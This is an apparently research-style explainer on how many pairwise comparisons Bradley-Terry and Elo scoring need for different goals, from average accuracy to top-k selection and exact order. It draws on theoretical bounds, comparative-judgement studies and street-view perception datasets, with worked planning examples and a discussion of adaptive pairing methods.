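Yes, the growth depends on the goal. If the scores only have to be accurate on average, the number of comparisons can grow in proportion to the number of items. If every score has to be accurate, the growth is log-linear. Finding the exact set of best items also requires a log-linear number of comparisons, provided that a clear gap separates them from the rest. Putting all the items in exact order requires far more comparisons, and the total can grow with the cube of the number of items.

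These rates apply to random pairs and judges who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

### A small average error

The best possible precision of one item's score follows from the information in its comparisons. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2021), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, calculate it by treating the opponents' scores as known. The information is then the sum of p(1 − p) over the item's comparisons, where p is its chance of winning each one, so c comparisons supply at most c/4 units. The variance of the score is at least the inverse of that, 4/c, which gives:

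standard error of a score ≥ 2/√c logits, or about 347/√c Elo points

With 30 comparisons, the standard error of an item's score is at least 63 points, and with 100 it is at least 35. The gap between two such items has a standard error √2 times as large, so at least 90 points with 30 comparisons each and 49 with 100.

In practice the opponents' scores are also uncertain, but in a large random network this adds little to the standard error. Uneven matches increase it more. If the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 174 points, the average comparison provides about 0.18 units of information instead of 0.25, and the standard error at 30 comparisons rises from 63 points to about 74.

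This calculation does not depend on the number of items, and the bounds in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* likewise show that the total number of comparisons needed for a fixed average error grows linearly with the number of items. In a well-connected design, the squared errors of all N scores add up to a constant times N²/m, where m is the total number of comparisons, so the average squared error per item is a constant times N/m. A maximum-likelihood fit achieves this rate, and no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

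The researchers also checked the result by simulating random comparisons in collections of different sizes. When they divided the total squared error by N², the curves for all sizes converged to a single curve. Narimanzadeh and colleagues found a similar data collapse, but here the curves line up under linear growth.

The proof assumes that the true scores stay within a fixed range, because the error has no upper limit if items can be arbitrarily far apart. It also assumes a connected comparison graph. Random pairing misses some items, about 45 in a million with ten comparisons per item, but these hardly affect an average.

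The growth rate also stays the same when judges are asked a different question. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* finds that only the multiplier changes when judges give numerical ratings, or when they pick the best of a small group of items instead of the better of two.

### A fixed share of correct labels

Labelling each item as above or below the median is also a goal about averages, since it allows some mistakes. Suppose that the true scores follow a bell curve with variance σ² and that the errors follow one with variance v. The correlation between true and estimated scores is then ρ = σ/√(σ² + v), and a standard result for bell curves gives the share of items on the correct side of the median:

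share correct = ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π

To get 80% of the labels right, the error variance can be at most 0.53 times the variance of the true scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 174 points, that takes roughly 10 comparisons per item. Getting 90% right takes about 52, and 95% about 220. These numbers are the same for 1,000 items as for a million, because the proportion of items close to the median, where mistakes are likely, doesn't change with the size of the collection.

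The spread of the scores matters much more than the size of the collection. If the standard deviation is only 87 points, reaching 80% accuracy takes about 34 comparisons per item. That is close to the 32 that Narimanzadeh and colleagues projected for 1,000 Twitter conversations.

### Every score close to the truth

A low average error can hide a large error in a single score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 comments have a root-mean-square error of 63 points. If one of those scores is then off by 500 points, the root-mean-square error rises only to 65. A researcher who wants the overall distribution of toxicity can ignore this, but a website that removes comments based on their individual scores may not be able to.

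In *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017) therefore bound the largest error in any item's worth. They prove that this error, as a fraction of the largest worth, is at most a constant times √(ln N / c). The bound holds both for Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, and for a maximum-likelihood fit with a penalty on extreme scores. It applies even when there are barely enough random pairs to reach every item.

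To keep this bound fixed, c must grow with ln N, so the total number of comparisons grows as N ln N. This agrees with the earlier rough calculation, in which getting every score within 100 points took 167 comparisons per item for 1,000 items and 333 per item for a million.

### The top k items

Many studies only need to find the best items, or the worst. Suppose a moderator wants the 100 most toxic of 1,000 comments. The difficult part is separating the 100th comment from the 101st. If the gap between those two is g logits and every estimated score is within g/2 of the truth, the selection must be correct. Putting an error of g/2 into the formula for the largest error gives:

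c ≈ 32 ln N / g²

For a gap of 200 points, this takes as many comparisons as getting every score within 100 points. For a gap of 100 points, it takes four times as many.

Chen and Suh (2015), in *Spectral MLE*, proved that the total must grow this way. They define the gap, Δ, as the difference between the two items' worths divided by the largest worth. If the number of random comparisons is below a certain constant times N log N / Δ², every method has a substantial chance of picking the wrong set for some collections. Their method reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, by running Rank Centrality and then re-estimating each item's worth separately. Chen, Fan and colleagues later showed that the second step is unnecessary.

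Planning which pairs to compare doesn't remove this logarithm, although it can when the only goal is to reach every item. *Top-K Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2016) proved the same minimum for any set of pairs that the researcher fixes in advance.

The result also holds without the Bradley-Terry model. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) makes no assumption about how the winning probabilities of different pairs are related. It ranks items by their number of wins and measures the gap as a difference in the chance of beating a randomly chosen item. Counting wins almost certainly finds the right set if this gap is at least 8√(ln N / c). If the gap can be as small as one-seventh of √(ln N / c), then for every method there are some collections on which its chance of failing is at least one in seven.

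Counting wins does better in Shah and Wainwright's design than in Negahban and colleagues' simulations, where judges kept comparing the same pairs. Shah and Wainwright allow any pair to come up in each round, so differences in opponents' strength average out.

The two limits, 8 and 1/7, differ by a factor of 56, so the corresponding numbers of comparisons differ by a factor of about 3,100. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) narrowed this range without changing the growth rate. Suppose the 100th-ranked of 1,000 items is 10 percentage points more likely than the 101st to beat a random item. Shah and Wainwright's guarantee requires about 44,000 comparisons per item, though it then allows almost no chance of error. Under the newer bound, about 6,400 are enough for a 99% chance of success.

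Even the smaller number is large, and most collections have no such gap. If 1,000 comments are spread evenly over 1,000 Elo points, neighbouring comments are only 1 point apart. By the formula above, finding exactly the right 100 would take nearly 7 million comparisons per item.

Allowing some mistakes near the boundary makes the task much easier. Getting every score within about 20 points of the truth takes about 4,000 comparisons per item, and at that accuracy at most 20 of the 100 selected comments are wrong. If the researcher accepts a fixed share of wrong choices and does not need a worst-case guarantee, linear growth is enough.

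### The exact order of closely packed items

For an exact order, every pair of neighbours has to be the right way round. The difference between two estimated scores has a variance of about 8/c when the items are evenly matched. If the true gap is g, the chance that the estimates reverse it is therefore roughly exp(−g²c/16). With N items there are N − 1 pairs of neighbours, so this chance has to be below about 1/N, which requires:

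c ≈ 16 ln N / g²

Now suppose the items are spread evenly over a fixed range of R logits. The gap between neighbours is about R/N, and substituting this into the formula gives:

c ≈ 16 N² ln N / R²

m = cN/2 ≈ 8 N³ ln N / R²

The total number of comparisons therefore grows in proportion to N³ log N. Over a range of 1,000 Elo points, 10 items need about 560 comparisons, 100 items need 1.1 million and 1,000 items need 1.7 billion. At ten seconds per comparison, 1,000 items would take 4.6 million hours. These totals are too low, because they treat all the items as evenly matched.

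The cubic growth comes from fitting more items into the same range of scores. Doubling the number of items halves the gaps between neighbours, and distinguishing neighbours half as far apart takes four times as many comparisons per item. With twice as many items, the total is slightly more than eight times as large because of the logarithmic factor.

Chen, Gao and Zhang's theorem gives the same rate. It establishes the smallest possible number of misordered pairs when the gaps between neighbours are all of similar size. It requires each item to have many more than ln N different opponents, which is easy to arrange here because judges have to compare a typical pair many times anyway.

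Even spacing is the best case. As Chen and Suh point out, the gaps cannot add up to more than the range, so the smallest gap is never larger than the average one. If the true scores are scattered at random over the range, the closest two are typically about R/N² apart. Telling those two apart with random pairing takes a total number of comparisons that grows as N⁵.

### The exact order when neighbours stay far apart

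The growth is slower if each new item extends the range of scores, so that the gap between neighbours stays the same. Neighbours are then no harder to tell apart in a larger collection, but most random comparisons are between items so far apart that the result is almost certain.

Chen, Gao and Zhang illustrate this with four players whose scores are 201, 200, 199 and 0 logits. If the first two never meet, their results against the third player can still show which of them is better, since the first should beat that player 88% of the time and the second 73%. Games against the fourth player don't help, because both always win.

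With a constant gap of g logits, adding up p(1 − p) over all of an item's possible opponents gives about 1/g, however many items there are. A random opponent therefore supplies only about 1/(gN) units of information on average. The same reasoning as before then leads to:

c ≈ 4N ln N / g

m ≈ 2N² ln N / g

The total grows with N² log N. For 1,000 items 100 points apart, it is about 24 million comparisons, or 48 for each pair.

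The theorem only covers gaps that shrink faster than 1/ln N as the collection grows, which narrowly excludes a constant gap, but a simpler argument confirms the rate. With order N² log N comparisons, judges see every pair order log N times, which is enough for a majority vote to get every pair right. With many fewer, some pairs of neighbours will have almost no comparisons between items near them in the order, and comparisons between distant items cannot make up for that.

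A constant gap between neighbouring scores is unrealistic for a large collection. If 1,000 comments were ranked with 100 points between neighbours, the scores would span about 100,000 points, and the odds of a judge picking the most toxic comment over the least toxic would be about 10²⁵⁰ to 1. Human judgements of one quality are likely to cover a much narrower range, so new items mostly fall between existing ones.

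The scoring method can also affect the growth. Shah and Wainwright consider a model in which the better item wins any comparison with the same probability, say 60%, however far apart the two are. Items next to each other in the ranking differ very little in their total wins, so ranking by total wins takes order N³ log N comparisons. A separate majority vote on each pair would take only order N² log N, since no pair is harder than any other.

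An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit seems to work well for data that follow the Bradley-Terry model. Chen, Gao and Zhang's proof uses a more elaborate method that first sorts the players into leagues of similar strength. In their simulations with 1,000 players, a single fit to all the results was about as accurate as the league method, and Rank Centrality was much less accurate.

### Choosing pairs as the answers arrive

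Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, worked out how far adaptive pairing can reduce these totals. If the better of an item and its closest rival wins with probability 1/2 + Δ, that item needs on the order of ln N / Δ² comparisons, plus a smaller term. Their algorithm achieves this.

If neighbours stay a constant distance apart, the total is of order N log N, so adaptive pairing removes a factor of N. If the items are packed evenly into a fixed range, Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the total is still of order N³ log N, because an adaptive method can skip comparisons between distant items but must still separate neighbours that are almost equal. Ren and colleagues also show that letting judges pick the best of a larger group doesn't improve this worst case under the corresponding model.

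Few studies need an exact order. If items only need to be close to their true places on average, Chen, Gao and Zhang's results imply that the total number of comparisons again grows linearly with the number of items, when the error is measured as a share of the collection. For 1,000 items spread evenly over 1,000 Elo points, 100 comparisons per item would leave a typical item about 40 places from its true position, or 4% of the collection. With a million items over the same range and the same number of comparisons per item, it would be about 40,000 places away, which is still 4%.

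### The goals side by side

The sources in the table establish or support the growth rates. The numbers of comparisons per item are the rough estimates for random pairs worked out above.

| Goal | Growth of the total | Per item, N = 1,000 | Per item, N = 1,000,000 | Source for the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error of 63 points | N | 30 | 30 | *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* |
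| 80% of labels correct, if scores have a standard deviation of 174 points | N | 10 | 10 | Follows from the average error |
| Every score within 100 points | N log N | 167 | 333 | Chen, Fan and colleagues |
| Exact top k, with a 200-point gap at the boundary | N log N | 167 | 333 | Chen and Suh; Shah and Wainwright |
| Exact order, with neighbours 100 points apart | N² log N | 48,000 | 96 million | Chen, Gao and Zhang, extended to a constant gap |
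| Exact order, with items spread evenly over 1,000 points | N³ log N | 3.3 million | 6.7 trillion | Chen, Gao and Zhang; Chen and Suh |

### Log-linear growth for binary labels

In theory, then, linear growth should be enough for the binary labels that Narimanzadeh and colleagues studied, but they found log-linear growth. Their use of the Elo system doesn't explain the difference, because with a fixed K-factor, how far an item's score has moved towards its final level depends on how many comparisons the item has had, not on the size of the collection.

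Their rule is still safe for planning, because the surplus grows slowly. Going from 1,000 items to a million only doubles the comparisons per item. The rule is not safe for other goals. A pilot that measures the share of correct labels is a poor guide to how many comparisons an exact top 100 would need, and scaling up log-linearly from the number needed to order 41 items exactly would give far too few.

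Their simulated collections varied too little in size to separate the two rates easily. Even if log-linear growth were necessary, giving every item the same number of comparisons would lower the f1 score by only about 0.02, from around 0.8, between the smallest collection and the largest.

A wider simulation, with collections of 100 to 1,000,000 items, could settle the question. Every collection would have the same spread of true scores, the same kind of judges, and an average of about 50 comparisons per item. The share of correct labels should stay near 90% at every size if the number of comparisons needed grows linearly, but fall from 90% to about 84% if the growth is log-linear, because ln N triples over that range. Scoring the same answers with both a batch fit and the Elo system would show whether any logarithmic factor comes from the scoring method. The experiment wouldn't need human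 judges, because their consistency affects the multiplier and not the growth rate.

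## How many comparisons per item have real studies needed?

Researchers have studied the question most closely in education, where 10 to 14 comparisons per item usually give moderately reliable scores and 26 to 37 give very reliable ones. Studies of images report similar or somewhat higher numbers. The number per item does not clearly rise with the size of the collection, although few of these studies scored more than 1,000 items.

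### How researchers estimate reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in the estimated scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from error. A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance comes from real differences. Researchers have two common ways to estimate reliability.

The first uses the standard errors from the Bradley-Terry fit and goes by the name of scale separation reliability, or SSR:

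SSR = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated scores

Suppose the estimated scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and each has a standard error of 0.6. The variances are 2.25 and 0.36, so the SSR is (2.25 − 0.36) / 2.25 = 0.84.

The second method splits the judges at random into two groups, fits scores to each group's answers separately and calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this, typically 100 or 1,000 times, and takes the average or median correlation. This split-halves reliability underestimates the reliability of scores fitted to all the judgements, because each set of scores uses only half of them. A common correction, the Spearman-Brown formula, turns a correlation of r into 2r / (1 + r), so 0.70 becomes 0.82.

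The two estimates can differ widely when there are few judges, because the standard errors ignore each judge's personal tastes. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated both estimates for 101 sets of human comparisons. The median was 0.91 for SSR and 0.79 for split halves. In one set, with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 but the two halves correlated at 0.26.

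Kinnear and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They tested this by splitting the judges into two halves in each of the 64 sessions that had not used adaptive pairing. In 32 of the 35 sessions where one half had an SSR above 0.8, its scores correlated above 0.7 with those of the other half.

### Essays and other student work

Education researchers call the method comparative judgement. Kinnear and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis of 49 educational assessments, each with between 6 and 1,089 items. According to that meta-analysis, a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37.

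Their own collection also includes other fields, with items from cold-brew coffee to Brazilian ministries. They recommend at least 20 comparisons per item. Their abstract gives the number as ten because it divides the total number of comparisons by the number of items, while each comparison involves two items. This factor of two is easy to get wrong, and one passage of Kinnear and colleagues' paper calculates the total for 20 comparisons per item by multiplying the number of items by 20, which would be twice as many comparisons as they intend.

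Twenty comparisons per item do not guarantee reliable scores. According to their regression, an average session with 20 comparisons per item has an SSR of about 0.85 and a split-halves reliability of about 0.66, or 0.79 after the Spearman-Brown correction. Three sessions in which ordinary consumers compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas had an SSR below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item. Consumers often disagree about food, so the scores can reflect only small differences in average popularity.

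*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends a higher number, 41 comparisons per item, based on simulations with 20 to 100 items. This number is meant to make the reliability estimate (SSR) accurate, which takes more data than making the scores useful. SSR can be too high when judges apply different standards, and perhaps also when the true scores have a standard deviation below 1 logit.

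Individual studies often use fewer comparisons per item. In *Sleep supports the consolidation of newly learned statistical concepts*, a psychology experiment, ten lecturers compared students' explanations of a statistical concept, and each explanation appeared in 20 comparisons. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) examines 150 English essays that judges compared in random pairs, about 13 times per essay. Eight of the essays won or lost every comparison, whereas about 0.03 would be expected to do so if all the essays were equally good. A collection with a wide range of quality therefore needs a penalty on extreme scores much sooner than the calculation for evenly matched items suggests.

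### Photographs, videos and tweets

Clark, Howard and colleagues (2018), in *Why rate when you could compare*, introduced EloChoice, a software package that calculates Elo scores for fixed items and averages them over many random orders. They tested it on photographs of 82 men with their faces blurred. Judges saw two photographs at a time and picked the stronger man. Each judge saw every photograph in two different pairs, so the 56 laboratory judges made 112 comparisons per photograph and the 96 online judges made 192.

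To find out how many judges they needed, Clark and colleagues added judges one at a time and recalculated a consistency index after each. The index is based on how often the photograph with the higher current score won, with more weight on pairs that were further apart in score. It levelled off after roughly 30 judges in the laboratory and 40 online, or about 60 and 80 comparisons per photograph. They suggest using this as a guide to how many judges a stable ranking needs.

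That guide is probably too cautious, because the index measures how predictable the answers are, not how precise the scores are. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only the first quarter of the laboratory judges, with 28 comparisons per photograph. The scores' correlation with the men's measured grip strength fell from 0.44 to 0.38, and their correlation with body size fell from 0.65 to 0.57, so each kept about 87% of its original value. With all the data, the laboratory and online scores correlated at 0.97, which is strong evidence of reliability because the two groups had no judges in common.

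A much smaller study compared Elo scores with the scores normally used in comparative judgement. People saw pairs from a set of ten tweets about Brexit and picked the funnier one. The rankings from the two methods had a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs put in the same order minus the share put in opposite orders) of 0.96, which means they disagreed on only about one of the 45 possible pairs. This is encouraging, but ten items are too few to show how the methods compare when each item is compared with only a small fraction of the others.

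Researchers who study image and video quality often collect far more data. *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions* (2024) lists the TID 2008 dataset as having about 256,000 judgements on roughly 2,000 image triplets, or nearly 130 per triplet. For *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a collection of compressed videos, at least ten people judged each pair, so if a video had ten versions, each version would appear in at least 90 comparisons. Judges only compared versions of the same original, so the comparisons alone cannot place different videos on a common scale.

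### Very large collections of street views

The largest collections have the fewest comparisons per item. *Deep Learning the City* (2016) presents Place Pulse 2.0, in which 81,630 online volunteers made 1,169,078 comparisons of about 111,000 street photographs from around the world. These comparisons covered six questions, such as which place looks safer or more boring. *UrbanAlign* (2026) counts 360,095 pairs for the safety question, or about 6.5 comparisons per image. Only 1,412 of those pairs received two or more votes.

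That is well below what reliable scores for individual images seem to require. Gu, Quintana and colleagues (2025), in *Designing effective image-based surveys for urban visual perception*, conclude that robust results need more than 22 comparisons per image, or more than 12 ratings per image on a numerical scale. Comparing every Place Pulse image 22 times would take about 1.2 million comparisons for the safety question alone.

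Later studies apply the threshold of 22 to different scoring methods. *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025) appears to apply it to a score based on each image's wins and the strength of its opponents. It gives a threshold of 29 for TrueSkill, a Bayesian rating system that Microsoft developed for multiplayer games. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) uses 22 for TrueSkill and discards every Place Pulse image with fewer safety votes. The remaining images have more than three times the dataset's average number of safety votes.

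Other street-view collections vary just as much. *AI-EDI-SPACE* (2024) has 19,990 comparisons of 7,833 images from Montreal, or about five per image across all its questions. *Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) compares each of 1,000 images from Chengdu with an average of 40 others.

These numbers partly reflect different goals. Researchers often use a very large collection to train a model that predicts people's answers from the image itself. Such a model can learn from thousands of similar photographs what makes a street look safe, even if each photograph's score is unreliable. More data may not always help. *Wildly Efficient*, which looks for the smallest amount of data such models need, found that more labels improved predictions of some qualities, while results for others fluctuated.

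### Does the number per item rise with the size of the collection?

In theory it should not for random pairs, because reliability depends on the average squared error, which needs only linear growth in the total.

Data from real studies agree with the theory but cannot rule out a slow rise in the comparisons needed per item as the number of items grows. In the earlier meta-analysis of 49 assessments, SSR was significantly related to the number of comparisons per item, but not to the number of items or any other design feature. Kinnear and colleagues then fitted a regression to the 64 sessions without adaptive pairing. SSR rose by 0.08 for each tenfold increase in the total number of comparisons and fell by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in the number of items. Taken literally, the regression implies that ten times as many items would need only about four times as many comparisons to reach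 the same SSR, and so fewer comparisons per item.

That apparent saving may only reflect differences between the studies, since small and large collections contained different kinds of items. The regression also could not detect a logarithmic rise in the number of comparisons needed per item. Going from 40 items, the median in the full sample, to 1,000 raises ln N by 87%. If the number needed rose by that much but researchers kept the number they used constant, the regression implies that SSR would fall by only about 0.02. Differences between studies would easily hide such a small effect, and only four of the 101 sessions had more than 1,000 items.

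*Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement* (Gürel, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) simulated collections of 250, 500 and 1,000 items whose true scores had a standard deviation of 1 logit. The simulation added comparisons until every item's standard error was below a chosen limit. The table shows the average number of comparisons per item this took. The last column shows what 1,000 items would have needed if growth from 250 items had been log-linear.

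| Limit on the standard error | 250 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 1,000 items under log-linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 logits (69 points) | 30.6 | 30.5 | 30.4 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 logits (61 points) | 39.2 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 49.0 |
| 0.30 logits (52 points) | 52.6 | 51.7 | 51.4 | 65.7 |

The number of comparisons per item stayed flat as the number of items grew, so the total grew linearly. Reliability also stayed flat, at about 0.86, 0.89 and 0.92 for the three limits. The simulation used adaptive pairing, so it supports the theory for random pairs only indirectly.

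This is consistent with the log-linear growth needed to get every score close to the truth, because a standard error measures the typical error, not the largest one.

### Planning a study of 500 items

Suppose a researcher wants to score 500 texts with a reliability of 0.8 by comparing random pairs. The researcher expects the true scores to follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, or about 260 Elo points. The calculation has four steps.

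1. **Find the error the target allows.** Reliability is the true variance divided by the sum of the true variance and the error variance. The true variance is 1.5² = 2.25, so the error variance can be at most 2.25 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.5625. This is a standard error of 0.75 logits, or 130 points.
2. **Find the information in an average comparison.** The gap between two random items has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 = 2.12 logits. Averaged over gaps of that size, the information in a comparison, p(1 − p), is about 0.146, compared with 0.25 for an even match.
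3. **Calculate the comparisons per item.** The error variance is about 1 / (0.146 × c), where c is the number of comparisons per item. Setting this equal to 0.5625 gives c = 1 / (0.146 × 0.5625), or about 12.
4. **Calculate the total.** The study needs 500 × 12 / 2 = 3,000 comparisons, or 2.4% of the 124,750 possible pairs.

The result is slightly optimistic because it treats the opponents' scores as known. With 12 comparisons per item, the uncertainty in those scores increases the error variance by roughly 10%. The second step also uses an average, although the highest and lowest items rarely meet a close opponent, and accounting for this adds about another 11%. The reliability would therefore be nearer 0.77, and reaching 0.8 would take about 15 comparisons per item, or 3,750 in total.

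The assumed spread of the true scores matters more than either correction. The table repeats the simple calculation for other spreads and targets.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability 0.7 | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit (174 points) | 13 | 22 | 50 |
| 1.5 logits (261 points) | 7 | 12 | 27 |
| 2 logits (347 points) | 5 | 8 | 19 |

In educational practice, a reliability of 0.7 has taken 10 to 14 comparisons per item, and 0.9 has taken 26 to 37. These numbers mostly fall between the first two rows. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* based its realistic case on 135 argumentative texts by secondary-school students. The texts' true scores had an estimated variance of 1.59, or a standard deviation of 1.26 logits. With that spread, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 16 comparisons per item.

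A pilot can measure the spread, and it doesn't need to cover every pair, unlike the pilot that Narimanzadeh and colleagues propose. With 50 randomly chosen texts and 30 comparisons of each, the pilot takes 750 comparisons and estimates the standard deviation with a typical error of about 12%. The first three steps don't depend on the number of items, so the same pilot would work for 5,000 texts, although they would need ten times as many comparisons in total.

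### When to stop

A researcher who can't run a pilot can check reliability as the answers come in. For random pairs, one practical rule is to collect at least 10 comparisons per item, then refit the scores after each further round and stop when SSR has been at least 0.8 in two successive rounds. The second round guards against stopping on a lucky result. If there are only a few judges, the researcher should also check split-halves reliability before stopping.

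Researchers can recalculate SSR during a study and stop when it reaches a chosen value, as was done in a 2022 study cited by Gürel and colleagues. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, nevertheless repeat an objection that SSR provides no stopping rule and that researchers must therefore fix the number of comparisons in advance.

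The SSR formula does need to change if the fit strongly penalises extreme scores. A Bayesian fit already pulls the scores together to allow for error, so subtracting the error again makes the reliability look too low. When the true reliability is 0.8, the formula gives only 0.75. Reliability should instead be estimated as the variance of the fitted scores divided by the sum of that variance and the scores' average posterior variance, which measures their remaining uncertainty. Jayasinghe and colleagues propose a similar measure, which compares the spread of the scores with their uncertainty. In their simulations it rose as the ranking became more accurate, so a researcher could use it to decide when to stop collecting comparisons without knowing the true order.

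Some items can have very uncertain scores even when the average is good. If decisions about individual items matter, the researcher can stop comparing each item once its standard error is small enough. Gürel and colleagues tried this on 50 essays by students learning English, and stopped comparing an essay when its standard error reached 0.40 logits or it had been compared 40 times. Four of the researchers acted as judges and made 754 comparisons, or about 30 per essay. The SSR was 0.89, and the scores correlated at 0.71 and 0.73 with experts' marks on two different scales.

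All but four essays met the limit. Those four were among the best, so they had few close rivals, and their standard errors were between 0.40 and 0.47 when they reached the maximum. The average comparison took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, so judging 50 essays took almost 34 hours. At that speed, the 3,000 comparisons in the 500-text example would take about 134 hours.

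## Can choosing the pairs cleverly reduce the number?

Yes, but the size of the reduction depends on the goal. If a study needs only moderately accurate scores, choosing the pairs well usually cuts the number of comparisons by less than half. If the study needs the exact order, it can cut the number by a factor of more than 100, provided that no two items are nearly equal.

### Schedules planned in advance

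The simplest improvement on random pairs is to compare every item equally often. With 5,000 random comparisons of 1,000 items, the average item is in ten comparisons, but about ten items are in three or fewer. Those items' ratings have standard errors of at least 200 Elo points, compared with 110 for an item with ten comparisons. If the researcher instead pairs off all the items in ten random rounds, every item is in exactly ten comparisons.

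Giving every item the same number of comparisons ensures that none is missed, but the gain in precision is smaller. The average error variance falls by about 11% at ten comparisons per item and by 5% at 20.

A schedule also has to assign each item to a place. Under the Bradley-Terry model, any connected layout eventually gives the right scores if judges compare each linked pair often enough. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) showed in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* that this can fail if the better item wins every comparison with the same probability, however close the two are. In a star design, for example, all the items better than the reference item would beat it equally often, so no number of answers could put them in order. Many other layouts have a similar weakness for some arrangements of the items. Assigning items to places at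 random makes good estimates possible in commonly used layouts and requires no extra comparisons.

### Why close matches are informative

Adaptive pairing uses the answers so far to choose the next pair. It usually pairs items with similar scores, because a comparison gives the most information about the gap between two scores when each item is equally likely to win. This information is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given item in the pair wins.

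| Gap in Elo points | Favourite wins | Information | Comparisons worth one even match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 91% | 0.083 | 3.0 |

The possible saving depends on how often random pairing produces lopsided matches. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 174 points, a random comparison supplies 0.18 units of information on average, compared with 0.25 for an even match, so using only even matches would save at most 28% of the comparisons. The maximum saving rises to 42% for a standard deviation of 261 points and 65% for 521 points.

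Real methods save fewer comparisons than perfectly even matches would, because they have to find out which items are close. The adaptive simulation by Gürel and colleagues, which had the smallest of these spreads, took about 30 comparisons per item to bring every standard error below 69 points. Perfectly even matches would have taken 25, and random pairing would take about 35 for an average item.

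### Choosing pairs by sorting

Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, propose using Quicksort, a standard computer method for putting a list in order:

1. Pick one item at random as the pivot, and have judges compare every other item with it.
2. Split the items into those that beat the pivot and those that lost to it.
3. Do the same within each group, with a new pivot, until every group has at most one item.
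4. Start again with all the items and new random pivots, until the budget runs out.
5. Ignore the orders that the sorting produced, and fit scores to all the answers by maximum likelihood.

One run on 1,000 items takes about 11,000 comparisons, or 22 per item. If the answers are consistent, about three-quarters of the comparisons are between items within 100 places of each other, versus 19% of random pairs. Neighbours in the final order are always compared, while two items 100 places apart are compared only 2% of the time.

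A single wrong answer can put an item on the wrong side of a pivot, and no later comparison in that run can correct this. The final maximum-likelihood fit can weigh that answer against those from other runs. Maystre and Grossglauser found that repeated sorting was as accurate as the best adaptive methods, took a tiny fraction of their computing time, and was much more accurate than random pairing.

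The theory behind it is less useful for planning. According to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), the proof needs on the order of (log N)⁵ runs to put all but a vanishing share of the items in their correct places. For 1,000 items, (ln N)⁵ is about 15,700.

### Choosing pairs by expected information

Another approach is to refit the scores regularly and look for the pairs that would add the most information. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a system of this kind for school design portfolios, developed at Goldsmiths, University of London:

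1. In the first round, the software pairs the portfolios at random, and each winner gets a point.
2. In the next three rounds, it pairs portfolios that have the same number of points, as in a Swiss chess tournament.
3. It then fits a score to each portfolio.
4. For each portfolio, it looks for an opponent about 0.67 logits (116 Elo points) away. It also balances the number of appearances and avoids showing a judge the same pair twice.
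5. After each further round, it refits the scores and chooses new pairs.

When two items' ratings differ by 0.67 logits, the higher-rated item has 2 to 1 odds of winning. Comparing them gives about 90% as much information as an even match, and the judges found it acceptably easy. In a 2009 trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 portfolios, or roughly 19 per portfolio, and the system stopped after 17 rounds.

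Pairing the items with the closest scores only approximates picking the most informative pair, because it ignores how uncertain the scores are. Suppose two items have equal scores, each with a standard error of 50 points. One more comparison reduces the variance of the gap between them by about 4%. If a new item with a standard error of 200 points is compared with a well-measured one 200 points away, the variance falls by about 20%, even though the match is less even.

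In simulations with 1,000 texts, Haak and Schaer found that pairing texts with similar scores was consistently more accurate than random pairing. They also tried dropping the highest and lowest 20% of the remaining texts after each round from the eighth onward. This reduced the comparisons from 12,000 to 4,759, while the rank correlation with the true order fell only from 0.92 to 0.89. Dropping texts this way suits a researcher who cares most about the middle of the range, for instance to place a cut-off there.

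Ranking short lists did even better, with a correlation of 0.93 from 300 lists of ten texts each. Haak and Schaer count each list as five comparisons, for a total of 1,500, but putting ten texts in order may take a person much longer than making five comparisons.

### Sorting with unreliable answers

Choosing pairs cleverly saves the most comparisons when the goal is an exact order. If judges never made mistakes, sorting N items would take about N log₂ N comparisons, or about 10,000 for 1,000 items. Computer scientists have worked out how many more are needed when judges make mistakes, usually by assuming that judges are equally likely to be wrong on every pair.

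*Noisy sorting without resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies the case where judges can compare each pair only once. The exact order can't be recovered in this case, because the order of two neighbours may depend on a single unreliable answer. But O(N log N) adaptive comparisons are enough to place every item within O(log N) places of its true position, and the average error per item doesn't grow with the size of the collection.

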